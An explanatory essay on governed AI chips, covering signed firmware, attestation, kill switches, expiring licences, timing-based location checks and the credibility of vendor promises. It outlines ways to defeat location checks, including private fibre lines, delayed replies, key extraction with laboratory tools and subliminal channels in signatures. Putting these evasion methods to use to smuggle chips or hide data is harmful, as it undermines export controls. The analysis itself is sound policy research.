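# Credible guarantees against remote disabling and data collection on governed AI chips

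## What governed AI chips are and what buyers fear

A governed AI chip is an AI processor with hardware, firmware or software features that let someone other than its owner verify or restrict its location or use. The United States wants such features in the chips its companies export, mainly to keep the most powerful ones out of China. Buyers abroad fear that the same features could be used to switch off hardware they have paid for, or to send information about their work to a foreign government. Vendors and researchers have responded with several kinds of assurance. Whether a government that distrusts the United States has reason to believe those assurances depends partly on how the chips work and partly on which laws the company that designs the chips must obey.

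### Chips, firmware and keys

An AI chip does the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Most of the chips in dispute are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games, and most come from Nvidia, a Californian designer whose chips TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. They are expensive and make up very little of the industry's output. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, while a single leading developer may train its models on more than 100,000 of them. Because so few companies design and make these chips, controlling them is practical, and one government has unusual power over everyone else's supply. The issuing state, today usually the United States, is the state whose law binds the chip's designer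 and which may order the designer to act.

An AI chip in a server needs two kinds of software to work. The driver runs on the server's ordinary processor and passes work to the chip. Firmware is low-level software that runs on the chip itself and controls how it starts and operates. Nvidia ships the firmware files in the same package as the driver, according to *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, a page of its driver documentation. A routine driver update can therefore also install new firmware.

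The chip runs only firmware that carries a valid digital signature. A digital signature relies on a pair of numbers. The holder of the secret number, the signing key, can produce signatures, and anyone with the matching public number can check them but cannot forge new ones. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page of Linux developer documentation, describes the startup sequence on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. A small security processor starts first, running code fixed permanently in the silicon. The driver sends it the firmware's address and a signature. The firmware starts and loads the rest only after the security processor has checked that signature. Whoever holds the signing key therefore decides what firmware the chip can run, and an owner who distrusts the official firmware cannot replace it with their own version.

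The same Linux page describes "knobs", settings that change the chip's behaviour without a firmware update. One example is the configuration of the links between chips. None of the page's examples stops a chip, but a chip's behaviour can still change while its firmware file stays the same.

Attestation is a signed statement that proves a chip's identity and which firmware it runs. The chip computes a mathematical fingerprint of its firmware and signs it with a secret key unique to that chip. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a reference value from the vendor. Nvidia describes the outcome as proof that the hardware is genuine and the firmware authentic, but "authentic" means that Nvidia signed it. A hidden function, meaning a capability the vendor has not disclosed to the buyer, would still pass attestation if it were in officially signed firmware. The certificates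 that authenticate a device's key also trace back to the vendor. For example, Nvidia holds the root key at the top of the certificate chain for its switch trays, the units that connect chips to one another. Attestation therefore protects a vendor or regulator from a dishonest owner better than it protects an owner from a dishonest vendor.

### Why states want governed chips

The most immediate reason is smuggling, typically of chips that a shell company buys legally in a third country and then ships to China. Location verification checks that a chip is within some distance of a known server, usually by timing signed replies. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, the server sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies after time *t* can be at most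 *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make this maximum smaller than the chip's true distance, provided the secret signing key stays inside the chip.

Some of this already exists. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States (companies that buy AI chips mainly to rent out their computing power) to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export-control office. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would legally require location checks.

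Export rules are a second motive for governing chips, and this one might benefit buyers. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if the US government could see where chips end up, it would have less reason to extend its controls to the countries smugglers pass through, and companies could go on selling there. But buyers will also notice that the same passage mentions deactivating chips that turn up in restricted countries.

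States might also want governed chips to verify agreements with each other. Two rivals that promise to limit their AI development each have reason to suspect the other of cheating, and signed records of how much computation their chips have done could ease that suspicion. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term, but on-chip meters and hardware off-switches as needing research and development. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues instead that the main obstacle to hardware governance is adoption, not technical feasibility. That seems right for location checks but premature for off-switches that must survive attack by a state that has the chip.

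### Four ways to lose the use of a chip

Arguments about "kill switches" tend to run together several quite different losses.

The bluntest control is a kill switch, meaning any function that lets an outside party stop or degrade a chip the owner already holds. Someone with the right key sends a signed instruction, or issues firmware with the same effect, and the chip halts or slows down. One design that O'Gara and colleagues describe caps how many chips may exchange data with each other. If a regulator lowers the cap, the chips limit or cut their connections. Each chip still computes, but the cluster may no longer be able to train a large model. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) treats a complete shutdown as too drastic, since it would disrupt harmless work on the same system, and favours finer control. That is a sensible engineering goal, but it will do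 little to reassure a buyer who distrusts whoever controls the throttle.

An expiring licence can disable a chip without anyone sending a command. In O'Gara and colleagues' scheme, a licence is a small signed file that permits a certain amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts the work done, and when the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until a new licence arrives. Each licence names one chip and has a serial number that increases with each new licence, so the owner can't share it between chips or use it twice. Intel On Demand already sells access to locked chip features in a similar way. Ansari mentions a proposal in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its performance. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would spread thousands of separate locks across the chip, making them very hard to remove.

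Someone has to decide to send a stop command, and may have to answer for it. A licence lapses if its issuer does nothing, whether because of sanctions or a broken network link. Location checks could work the same way. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, proposes requiring new chips to attest to their location in order to function. A failed check would then stop the chip, whatever the cause.

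If a vendor refuses to supply driver updates, security fixes or support, the chip still runs, but known flaws stay unpatched and new software gradually stops working with the old driver. The vendor can also cut off online services that owners come to depend on. Nvidia's attestation suite, for example, includes services that check a chip's report, supply the reference values for that check and confirm that certificates remain valid.

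Cutting off new supplies does not affect chips already installed, and it is the measure governments have actually used. Ansari rates export controls as deployable today, but judges that remote disablement still needs development and that importing states may never accept it. In March 2026 the trade magazine Capacity (2026) reported draft US rules that would require American approval for purchases of AI chips in virtually every country, up from roughly 40 under the existing controls. In December Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include in the annual defence bill a ban of at least 18 months on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts around three years. If so, a country that cannot buy replacements loses much of its capacity within a few years, even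 if nobody interferes with the chips it owns.

A promise of "no kill switch" covers stop commands and, if the vendor reads the phrase broadly, expiring licences. A vendor could keep that promise and still refuse support or halt sales. Nvidia's 2025 denial that its chips contain kill switches, even if true, therefore does not protect buyers from either.

### What could leave the data centre

The fear of data collection should also be broken down by type of data, which ranges from a serial number to a state's most secret models.

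In any remote check, the chip must identify itself so that the verifier knows which chip is answering. One chip's identity is of little interest, but a complete register would reveal how many chips a ministry or a national laboratory owns. A timing check also reveals something about location. It gives only a maximum distance from a server, but measurements from several servers narrow the area, and even a rough area may be too much to reveal about a military site.

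Telemetry is operating data, such as temperature, power use and load, that a system sends to another party. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as using server telemetry and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. Telemetry can also reveal what chips are being used for. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power consumption and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those results come from cloud systems whose users were not trying to hide anything. Even so, an outsider with a steady feed of telemetry might well learn when a foreign laboratory begins a large training run, without seeing its code.

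The buyer's own models and data are the most valuable information of all, and no location check needs them. Buyers fear that any outgoing channel could carry more than its stated contents. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that its authorisation step requires about ten kilobytes of output from the chip, and that this may raise concerns about data theft, especially in data centres deliberately kept off outside networks. Ten kilobytes is too small to hold a modern AI model, but it could hold about 300 standard 256-bit encryption keys, at 32 bytes each, and one stolen key may be all a spy needs. O'Gara and colleagues point out that computing hardware is a major target for espionage. They cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for American agencies to access users' voice messages, and which was never widely used.

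### The assurances and the buyers

Four assurances address these fears. Minimal disclosure means that a chip reports only what a check requires, for instance that it is within a set distance of a server. "No kill switch" is a promise that no outside party can stop or degrade the chip. Shared or escrowed control means that no single party may sign commands at will. Either a quorum of key holders must agree, written *k* of *n* (five of seven governments, say), or a third party holds the key and may release or use it only under agreed conditions. In an independent audit, a party that neither the vendor nor the issuing state controls examines chips, firmware, keys or servers.

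The value of any of these depends on the buyer. A rival state, above all China, has to assume that the United States would use every means of pressure it has in a crisis, so an assurance that rests on a vendor's good faith is worth little to it. A hedging state, which buys from both American and Chinese suppliers or keeps that option open, can accept some uncertainty as long as the American chip is a better choice than one from Huawei. Transformer names Huawei, a Chinese competitor, as the likely beneficiary if foreign governments come to see tracked chips as dubious.

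Allies and private firms worry about sovereignty, meaning who holds a veto over their plans, and about the privacy of their own work and their customers'. They seldom expect sabotage, but these milder objections can still cause a scheme to fail. Ansari expects chip-importing states to resist any power to disable chips remotely, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for AI verification, works with its members' consent and has no power to shut down a nuclear plant remotely.

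### Three questions for the evidence

To confirm that the function is absent now, inspectors would have to look well beyond the finished product. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* holds that outsiders would need to investigate its design, the manufacturing and how keys get into the chips in detail before they could trust the design.

Buyers also fear that someone could add a disabling or data-collection function after delivery. A chip that has neither when it arrives may receive different firmware with its next driver update, and the chip will run any firmware the vendor has signed. The owner can decline updates, but that means accepting the loss of support described above. A related worry is that governments will require more controls over time. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that some technology policy experts saw even a location requirement as a possible first step towards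 more intrusive controls on the chip.

A vendor's sincerity does not settle whether the issuing state can compel it to use a disabling function. Nvidia has strong commercial reasons not to disable its customers' chips, but it could still receive an order that it cannot lawfully refuse. Its policies also change with politics. Bloomberg described the November 2026 measures as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, as reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). A state cannot order the use of a function that does not exist, but it may be able to order the vendor to write and sign one, which could take only weeks if the chip accepts new firmware from its maker.

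## When a promise not to disable or spy can be believed

A vendor that could write and sign a disabling function within weeks can still promise never to do so. Economists and political scientists have debated since the 1950s when such promises should be believed, mostly in the context of wage talks, contracts and nuclear threats. They care less about whether the promiser is sincere than about what it would lose by breaking the promise.

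### Ways to bind oneself

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a party can gain by giving up some of its own freedom to choose. The essay also discusses promises, which people need whenever a deal leaves one side with a reason to cheat. A chip buyer faces this problem because it pays up front and then depends for years on what the vendor and the issuing state decide to do. Schelling's example of a useful promise is a company's legal "right" to be sued, without which the company would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts.

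Schelling describes substitutes for legal enforcement when no court can enforce a promise. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make the island useless. They can also rely on the prospect of future deals, because many agreements hold only while each side expects those deals to be worth more than cheating now. Schelling suggests building confidence in future deals through a series of small bargains. This works less well for chips, because a buyer that orders a few more each year has more to lose each year if the vendor breaks its promise.

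A party can also make its promise credible by handing over something it would hate to lose. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) used the old practice of giving hostages as a model for commerce, and observed that credible commitments mostly accompany irreversible, specialised investments. They are also reciprocal, but the chip trade looks one-sided. A ministry that has built its data centres and software around one vendor's chips can't recover that investment, while the vendor can sell its next batch elsewhere. To reduce this imbalance, the vendor might pledge a large deposit that the buyer keeps if anyone disables the chips.

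A hostage can fail to secure a promise because the giver values it less than the holder supposes, or because the holder proves unwilling to harm it. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* retells how John Marshal, a nobleman in twelfth-century England, gave King Stephen his second son as surety for an agreement and then broke it. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons, and Stephen did not carry out the threat. A chip buyer's hostage is its future orders, which it can withhold if the promise is broken. But the issuing state may care less about its chipmaker's revenue than the buyer supposes, and the buyer may keep ordering after a betrayal if nobody else sells chips as good.

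Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that would anger voters or other domestic audiences if they backed out. They can also sink costs by doing something that is costly at the time, such as mobilising troops. Nvidia's public denial that its chips contain kill switches is closer to tying hands, while building an inspection centre for foreign experts would sink costs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied these ideas to AI and adds costs that fall due in instalments, such as those of maintaining accounting tools for the chips in a data centre.

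In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, but this result does not hold under every change to the model. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) shows that bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both the expense of mobilising troops and the resulting improvement in the odds of winning. Spending on chip security similarly has two effects. A better security processor may help a buyer check the firmware, but it also gives the vendor firmer control over what the chip will run, so a vendor with bad intentions would gladly pay for it. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) states the general rule that a signal's credibility depends on its cost to a dishonest sender, regardless of its cost to an honest one.

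### When a promise enforces itself

Most of this comes down to a comparison. Let *G* be what the promiser would gain by breaking the promise, *L* the sales and trust it would lose if others found out, and *p* the chance that they would find out. With no court to enforce it, the promise holds only if

*pL* > *G*.

A seller that breaks its promise also loses business with other buyers who hear of the breach. Publicity matters because, as Schelling notes, nobody can stake a reputation on an outcome that stays secret.

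The figures below are invented, in billions of dollars, and for the moment they treat the issuing state and its vendor as one party.

| Invented case | Gain *G* | Loss if found out *L* | Chance of detection *p* | Expected cost *pL* | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling chips in a trade dispute | 2 | 40 | 90% | 36 | Yes |
| Collecting data in a trade dispute | 1.5 | 40 | 3% | 1.2 | No |
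| Disabling chips in a war | 200 | 30 | 100% | 30 | No |

In the trade dispute, disabling the chips might win a tariff concession worth $2 billion, but customers around the world would start ordering elsewhere. In a war, switching off the enemy's data centres could be worth a hundred times as much. It would also lose fewer sales, because sales to the enemy would already have stopped and some other customers would be more forgiving than in a tariff dispute. The same promise about the same chip is therefore harder to believe in a war.

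The main difference between disabling chips and collecting data from them is that the owner is less likely to notice data collection. An owner would easily notice chips that stopped working, though they might mistake a slight slowdown for a fault. Copying telemetry doesn't affect how the chips work. A promise not to spy can therefore be broken even in ordinary times, when a promise not to disable the chips would easily hold.

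Dividing both sides by *L* shows that a promise can be believed only if the chance of detection is above *G*/*L*. For data collection in the trade dispute, that threshold is 3.75%, so an audit that raised the chance from 3% to 10% would be enough. For disabling in the war, the threshold is 667%. Better detection cannot make a promise believable when the gain exceeds the loss, because the chance of detection would have to be above 100%.

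### Why a vendor cannot promise for its government

Treating the vendor and the state as one party makes the promise look stronger than it is. The vendor bears most of the lost sales, while the state gets most of the political gain. If the state counted only a twentieth of the $36 billion expected cost of disabling chips in the trade dispute, it would weigh $1.8 billion against a slightly larger gain. The state would then want to force the vendor to break a promise the vendor wanted to keep.

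*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states gain this sort of power. Global networks of finance and information tend to concentrate on a few hubs, partly because each new user gains most by joining the network that everyone else already uses. Companies build these hubs for profit, but a state with jurisdiction over a hub can collect the information passing through it or shut others out. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect, and they closely match the buyers' fears of spying and disabling. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the phenomenon by the bargaining advantage that such a position gives a state.

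One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. European and American banks set it up as a cooperative in the 1970s to avoid depending on a system owned by a single New York bank. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions used it. Yet the United States and its allies, acting together, could force SWIFT to hand over information and cut countries off. Shared ownership and a neutral location did not protect it from the states with jurisdiction over it, and a neutral body holding chip keys would likely face the same problem.

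To order a vendor to disable chips or collect data, a state needs both jurisdiction and domestic institutions that allow it to give the order. For internet communications, Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could make companies provide information but lacked the institutions to demand that they cut other states off. A buyer therefore has to consider which orders the state's law permits, as well as what the vendor intends.

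Farrell and Newman exclude goods that have many suppliers and need no network. That exclusion might cover a conventional machine tool, but it doesn't cover a governed chip, which comes from one of very few suppliers and still needs the vendor's signed firmware, and perhaps its servers, long after delivery.

### Why absence is hard to prove

A single demonstration can prove that a chip has a kill switch, but testing cannot prove that it has none, because a hidden function may be triggered only by a signed command that no tester will ever guess.

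Inspection can still shift the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a buyer sees a 20% chance that a chip contains a hidden function, and that an inspection would detect such a function half the time. Out of 100 such chips, 80 are clean and pass, and 10 of the 20 bad ones also pass. After a clean report, the buyer should put the chance of a hidden function at 10 in 90, or about 11%. A rival that began at 60% should end at 30 in 70, or about 43%, so an inspection that leaves the first buyer fairly comfortable would leave the rival close to even odds.

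When one party can't see whether the other has complied, they have to base the bargain on something they can observe. Schelling gives the example of someone who buys a vote in a secret election, can't see how the voter voted, and may have to pay according to who wins. A chip contract could similarly replace a ban on "spying" with terms the buyer can check. It could require that the chip send no message the buyer cannot read, or that the vendor publish the firmware's source code in a form from which the buyer can rebuild the exact file the chip runs. Such terms cover less than the buyer would like.

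### Removing, pricing and exposing an ability

Let *C* be the effort and expense of carrying out the act, such as writing new firmware or winning over other key holders. The promise then holds if *pL* + *C* > *G*. An assurance that removes an ability makes *C* prohibitive. One that makes the ability harder to use raises *C*, one that attaches a larger loss to its use raises *L*, and one that exposes it raises *p*.

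Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, which prevents the staff from opening it. The lock protects the staff as well as the money, because a robber gains nothing by threatening people who cannot open the door. Likewise, a vendor that cannot disable its chips has a good reason for not complying when a government orders it to do so.

For the promise to be believed, every way of disabling the chips remotely has to be removed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing AI chips in enclosures that wipe their secret keys, and optionally destroy the chip, if someone breaks in. The design keeps this mechanism separate from the rest of the system so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But the proposal also allows a rule under which the chip stops unless it receives a firmware update every three months or so, which amounts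 to an expiring licence.

A promise of "no kill switch" removes the ability to disable chips remotely only if it describes a design that later firmware cannot undo. Without such a design, the promise only discourages remote disabling by adding the embarrassment of breaking a public promise to *L*. *C* is still just the few weeks of engineering that a new function might take.

Minimal disclosure removes the ability to collect extra data if the chip cannot send more than the agreed reply. If the chip gathers more and the vendor only promises not to ask for it, that ability remains. In both cases, minimal disclosure limits data collection but does not prevent remote disabling.

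Shared or escrowed control works by raising the price of breaking a promise. Schelling imagines a house buyer who proves that he won't pay more than $16,000 by betting a third party $5,000 that he won't. The seller can defeat this by paying the third party a little to cancel the bet, but if the buyer had bet with many people, buying them all off might cost too much. Quorum control of signing keys relies on the same effect.

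How hard it is for the issuing state to break its promise depends on who holds the keys. Allies that would fight on its side might agree to disable the chips at once, and Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find a third party that all major powers would trust with this authority. The key-holding body's membership terms also matter. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars usually see commitment and signalling as alternative ways for an institution to influence states. If the issuing state could leave the body at will and take its keys, joining would signal good intentions but would not bind the state.

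Independent audits expose a vendor's ability to disable chips or spy through them, or its use of that ability. In the trade dispute, audits could make a promise hold that would otherwise fail. In the war, they cannot raise *p*, which is already 100%, but they are still useful because a distrustful buyer needs some kind of inspection before it can believe that a vendor has removed such an ability.

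### How much assurance a buyer needs

For many buyers, the vendor's interest in keeping its customers may be enough of a guarantee. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that chip-level controls could push customers towards suppliers in countries that look more neutral, such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel. It recalls that European and Asian firms sold alternatives to the Clipper chip by appealing to privacy and sovereignty. If suspicion alone can drive customers away, actual sabotage would drive away far more, and American chipmakers would lobby hard against it. The argument is good in peacetime, provided the rival chips are good enough for customers to switch.

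A buyer can reasonably accept some risk that the promise will fail. Suppose a country would lose $50 billion if its chips stopped working, and it puts the chance of war with the United States during their three-year life at 0.1%. Its expected loss is $50 million. If American chips are worth $1 billion more to it than the next best, it should buy them, even though it knows the promise would fail in a war. A rival with the same amount at stake that puts the chance of war at 5% has an expected loss of $2.5 billion and should refuse.

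A record of restraint also makes promises easier to believe. For *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2018), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. Respondents who read that China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam put more faith in its assurances and were about 13% less willing to resist the demand. Those who read that China had military superiority in the region found its threats more believable and its assurances less so. The respondents were ordinary citizens and the dispute did not involve chips. Still, the result on power suggests that US dominance in AI chips may make American promises of restraint harder to believe.

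A hostile state has good reason to ignore all this and plan for what the other side could do. Yoder notes that a prominent school of thought considers reassurance between states effectively impossible. Yoder does not go that far, but warns that a state's good behaviour under constraint is poor evidence of how it will behave once the constraint is gone. Years of good conduct while customers could turn to Huawei would be weak evidence of conduct in a war, when losing those customers no longer mattered.

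In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) goes further and disputes that states tie their hands at all. Reiter argues that they keep their commitments flexible because being dragged into the wrong war would be too harmful. Reiter's cases are promises to fight, whereas a promise not to disable chips is a promise not to act. But a government that dislikes losing options will probably also want to keep the option to disable chips, especially against a rival.

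A buyer that plans strictly for what a chipmaker could do has to rule out every foreign chip that accepts firmware from its maker, however well the maker has behaved. China can buy from Huawei instead and accept somewhat lower performance. A small state with no chip industry can only choose whose signed firmware its chips will accept. The likelihood of a serious conflict with the signer's government may matter more to that state than anything the vendor says.

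## Designs that limit what a chip reports

A buyer that has to run foreign firmware can still try to limit what its chips send out. Those limits can be strict for location verification, the check the United States most wants, because it requires only the chip's identity and its response time.

### How a reply time becomes a distance

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip, because satellite signals seldom reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a working attack that cost about $200. Timing a signed reply from the chip is harder to cheat. The server sends the chip a new random number to sign each time, so that no one can record an old reply and play it back from anywhere.

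Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. If the round trip takes 5 ms, the chip is at most about 500 km away. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and the equipment at both ends adds delay.

IAPS gives the example of a chip in a server in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 ms one way, so the chip is within 933 km of Tokyo and cannot be in China. If the buyer has resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 ms, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km. That rules out very little and doesn't prove that the chip is in China, but it gives investigators a reason to look.

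Delaying a reply only makes the chip look farther away, and nobody can send a reply early, because the chip cannot sign a number before receiving it. In *The Chip Security Act* (2026), ASF, an advocacy group, and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, conclude that nobody can make a chip look closer than it is. However, Avellar and Grunewald warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that private fibre lines can make a chip look closer.

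They describe different calculations. Circles based on the physical limit are safe but very wide, so many systems draw smaller ones by assuming that replies travel by ordinary, indirect internet routes. A smuggler with a direct private line can beat that assumption. IAPS estimates that leasing a fibre between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Attackers can also simply delay replies to fool systems that produce a best guess instead of only ruling places out. IAPS cites tests in which attackers moved a device's apparent location by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of escaping detection.

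Radio and laser links carry signals faster than fibre, at close to 300 km per millisecond. A server that allows for them must assume that a chip replying in 5 ms could be up to 750 km away. In the Osaka example, the limit for the honest chip in Tokyo would rise from 933 km to 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai. IAPS found from trials with real reply times that this stricter rule might fail honest chips more than half the time. A buyer whose chips slow down or stop after a failed check would care about these false failures at least as much as about privacy. An unsigned implementation outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests taking about 20 measurements, keeping the fastest, and flagging a chip only if suspicious readings persist for hours or days.

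### If someone extracts the key

An owner who reads out the chip's secret key can load it onto another device near the server. That device will send fast, correctly signed replies while the real chip runs somewhere else. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its chips' security features to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might extract the keys.

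One proposal is to identify each chip by tiny manufacturing differences. A program makes the processing units inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it serves as the chip's fingerprint. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it every time.

But each run took about 2.9 seconds, and the distance calculation works only if the server's operator knows almost exactly how long the chip takes to run the program. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 ms, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel also suggest keeping several fingerprinting programs secret and sending them in later rounds. That would make cheating harder, but the buyer would have to run unfamiliar foreign code on its chips whenever asked, which is a much bigger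 concession than signing a number.

### How much a location check reveals

A circle with a radius of 500 km covers about 785,000 square kilometres, more than the area of France. With several servers, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. IAPS expects that several dozen servers worldwide would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. The implementation outline cites a European test that located devices to within about 100 km using 80 servers, and an American one that needed 450 for similar precision. With excellent server coverage, the best methods IAPS found have a median error below 10 km, which might be precise enough to identify a particular data centre.

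In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says that location verification would reveal "not even where exactly the chip is". That is true when the network of servers is sparse, but the operator can later add servers to locate the chip more precisely, without changing anything on the chip. The buyer should therefore insist on a fixed list of servers and a fixed number of checks.

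The buyer can also protect its privacy by delaying replies. If both sides agree that any reply within 5 ms passes, the buyer's own equipment could hold each reply until just under 5 ms, and the operator would learn only that the chip was within 500 km. The two sides would have to agree on the delay beforehand, because AI Frontiers describes slowed replies as a possible sign of tampering.

An internet reply gives clues through its network address as well as its timing, because databases can often link the address to a place and a company. The implementation outline recommends checking both the address and the route the reply took. To hide the address, the buyer would have to pass replies through a relay elsewhere in the permitted area and accept the extra delay.

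Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip contact a server without identifying itself, calculate its own distance from the server and sign only the statement that it is "in an allowable area". The server's operator would never find out which chip had made contact. But the regulator would have to trust the chip's measurement, and the buyer would have to trust firmware that now has the chip's location.

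### Who runs the servers

Avellar and Grunewald give the job to chipmakers and estimate that a network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is small next to a large chipmaker's profits. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already relies on the company's own servers. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign paper in favour of the bill, argues that this arrangement prevents government surveillance because companies would hold the data and alert the authorities only to credible evidence of diversion. It also says that chipmakers already collect more revealing data, such as power use. Neither argument will do much to reassure a buyer who worries that the issuing state could demand the records. Transformer reports that a demonstration on Nvidia H100 chips used servers rented from an American cloud company, but that arrangement doesn't remove the worry either.

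If the issuing state ran the servers itself, it would have the records without needing to request them. Servers run by the buyer's own region would keep the records closer to the buyer, but the issuing state would fear false readings. IAPS cites research in which control of a third of the servers shifted a device's apparent location by about 700 km. A neutral body might satisfy both sides, but it would have to be based in some country, and the United States obtained SWIFT's records even though SWIFT is headquartered near Brussels.

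A mixed network, in which the vendor and the buyer's region each run some of the servers, looks more promising. The method in the implementation outline still works when a fraction of the servers are dishonest, so neither side could decide the result alone. This protects the measurement but not the buyer's privacy, since each operator would still see the readings from its own servers.

Dividing the information between organisations would help protect privacy. *Internet Location Verification* (2018) describes systems that separate users' identities from their locations, or spread their credentials across several organisations. For chips, the server operators could see the reply times for a chip's code number, while a separate registry knew who owned the chip and received only a pass or a fail. The split is useful only if at least one of the two is beyond the issuing state's legal reach. Otherwise,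 one government could order both to hand over their records and combine them.

### Yes-or-no answers

Regulators may also want telemetry, in which case a buyer could keep the logs on its own premises and send only a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its hash. In a dispute, the buyer could show an inspector the log for the day in question, and the inspector could confirm that it matched the hash sent at the time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) applies the idea to traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which avoids targeting individual chips.

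Hashing takes little compute and is ready for use, but it hides only what outsiders cannot guess. If a record contains either "Malaysia" or "Singapore", anyone can hash both words and see which result matches. The buyer has to add a secret random number to the record before hashing it to prevent this.

A hash also proves nothing about a file until the buyer discloses the file. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true, such as that a signed measurement falls inside a permitted region, without revealing anything else. *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* (2026) describes such proofs as practical on websites and phones, but reports that proof programs that leave out a condition they should enforce keep causing vulnerabilities in deployed systems.

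The reliability of such a proof depends on the measurement behind it. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) builds privacy into the measurement itself and mentions export controls on GPUs as a possible use. In this scheme, a device sends encrypted replies timed to fit every place in a region where it might be, so the verifiers cannot tell which reply is real. The device later proves that the real reply came from a permitted place.

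This approach is still theoretical. Colluding cheaters can defeat any version that uses only ordinary computers and signals, unless the designers make a further assumption, such as that the owner can't extract secrets stored in the hardware. The best-known alternative needs quantum communication. The privacy guarantee also assumes that the verifiers follow the protocol, though it allows for them trying to learn more from the replies. A buyer that distrusts the server operators can't assume they will follow it.

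Proofs about whole training runs are further away. Ansari cites a finding that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient at that scale. Standards are also unfinished: *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, a proposal submitted to the internet standards body IETF, has expired and a newer draft has replaced it. For now, a buyer could realistically use signed yes-or-no statements backed by hashed logs.

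A series of yes-or-no answers can still reveal a chip's location, because each well-chosen question can halve the area where the chip might be. Starting from the 500 km circle, ten such questions would leave less than 800 square kilometres, and twenty would leave less than one. An agreement should therefore fix the questions as well as the form of the answers.

### Secrets hidden in a signature

Every design so far depends on signed messages, and a signature can carry a hidden message. Simmons showed in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that a sender could give up some of a message's protection against forgery and use the bits that would have provided it to communicate secretly. Under reasonable conditions, detecting this "subliminal channel" could be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

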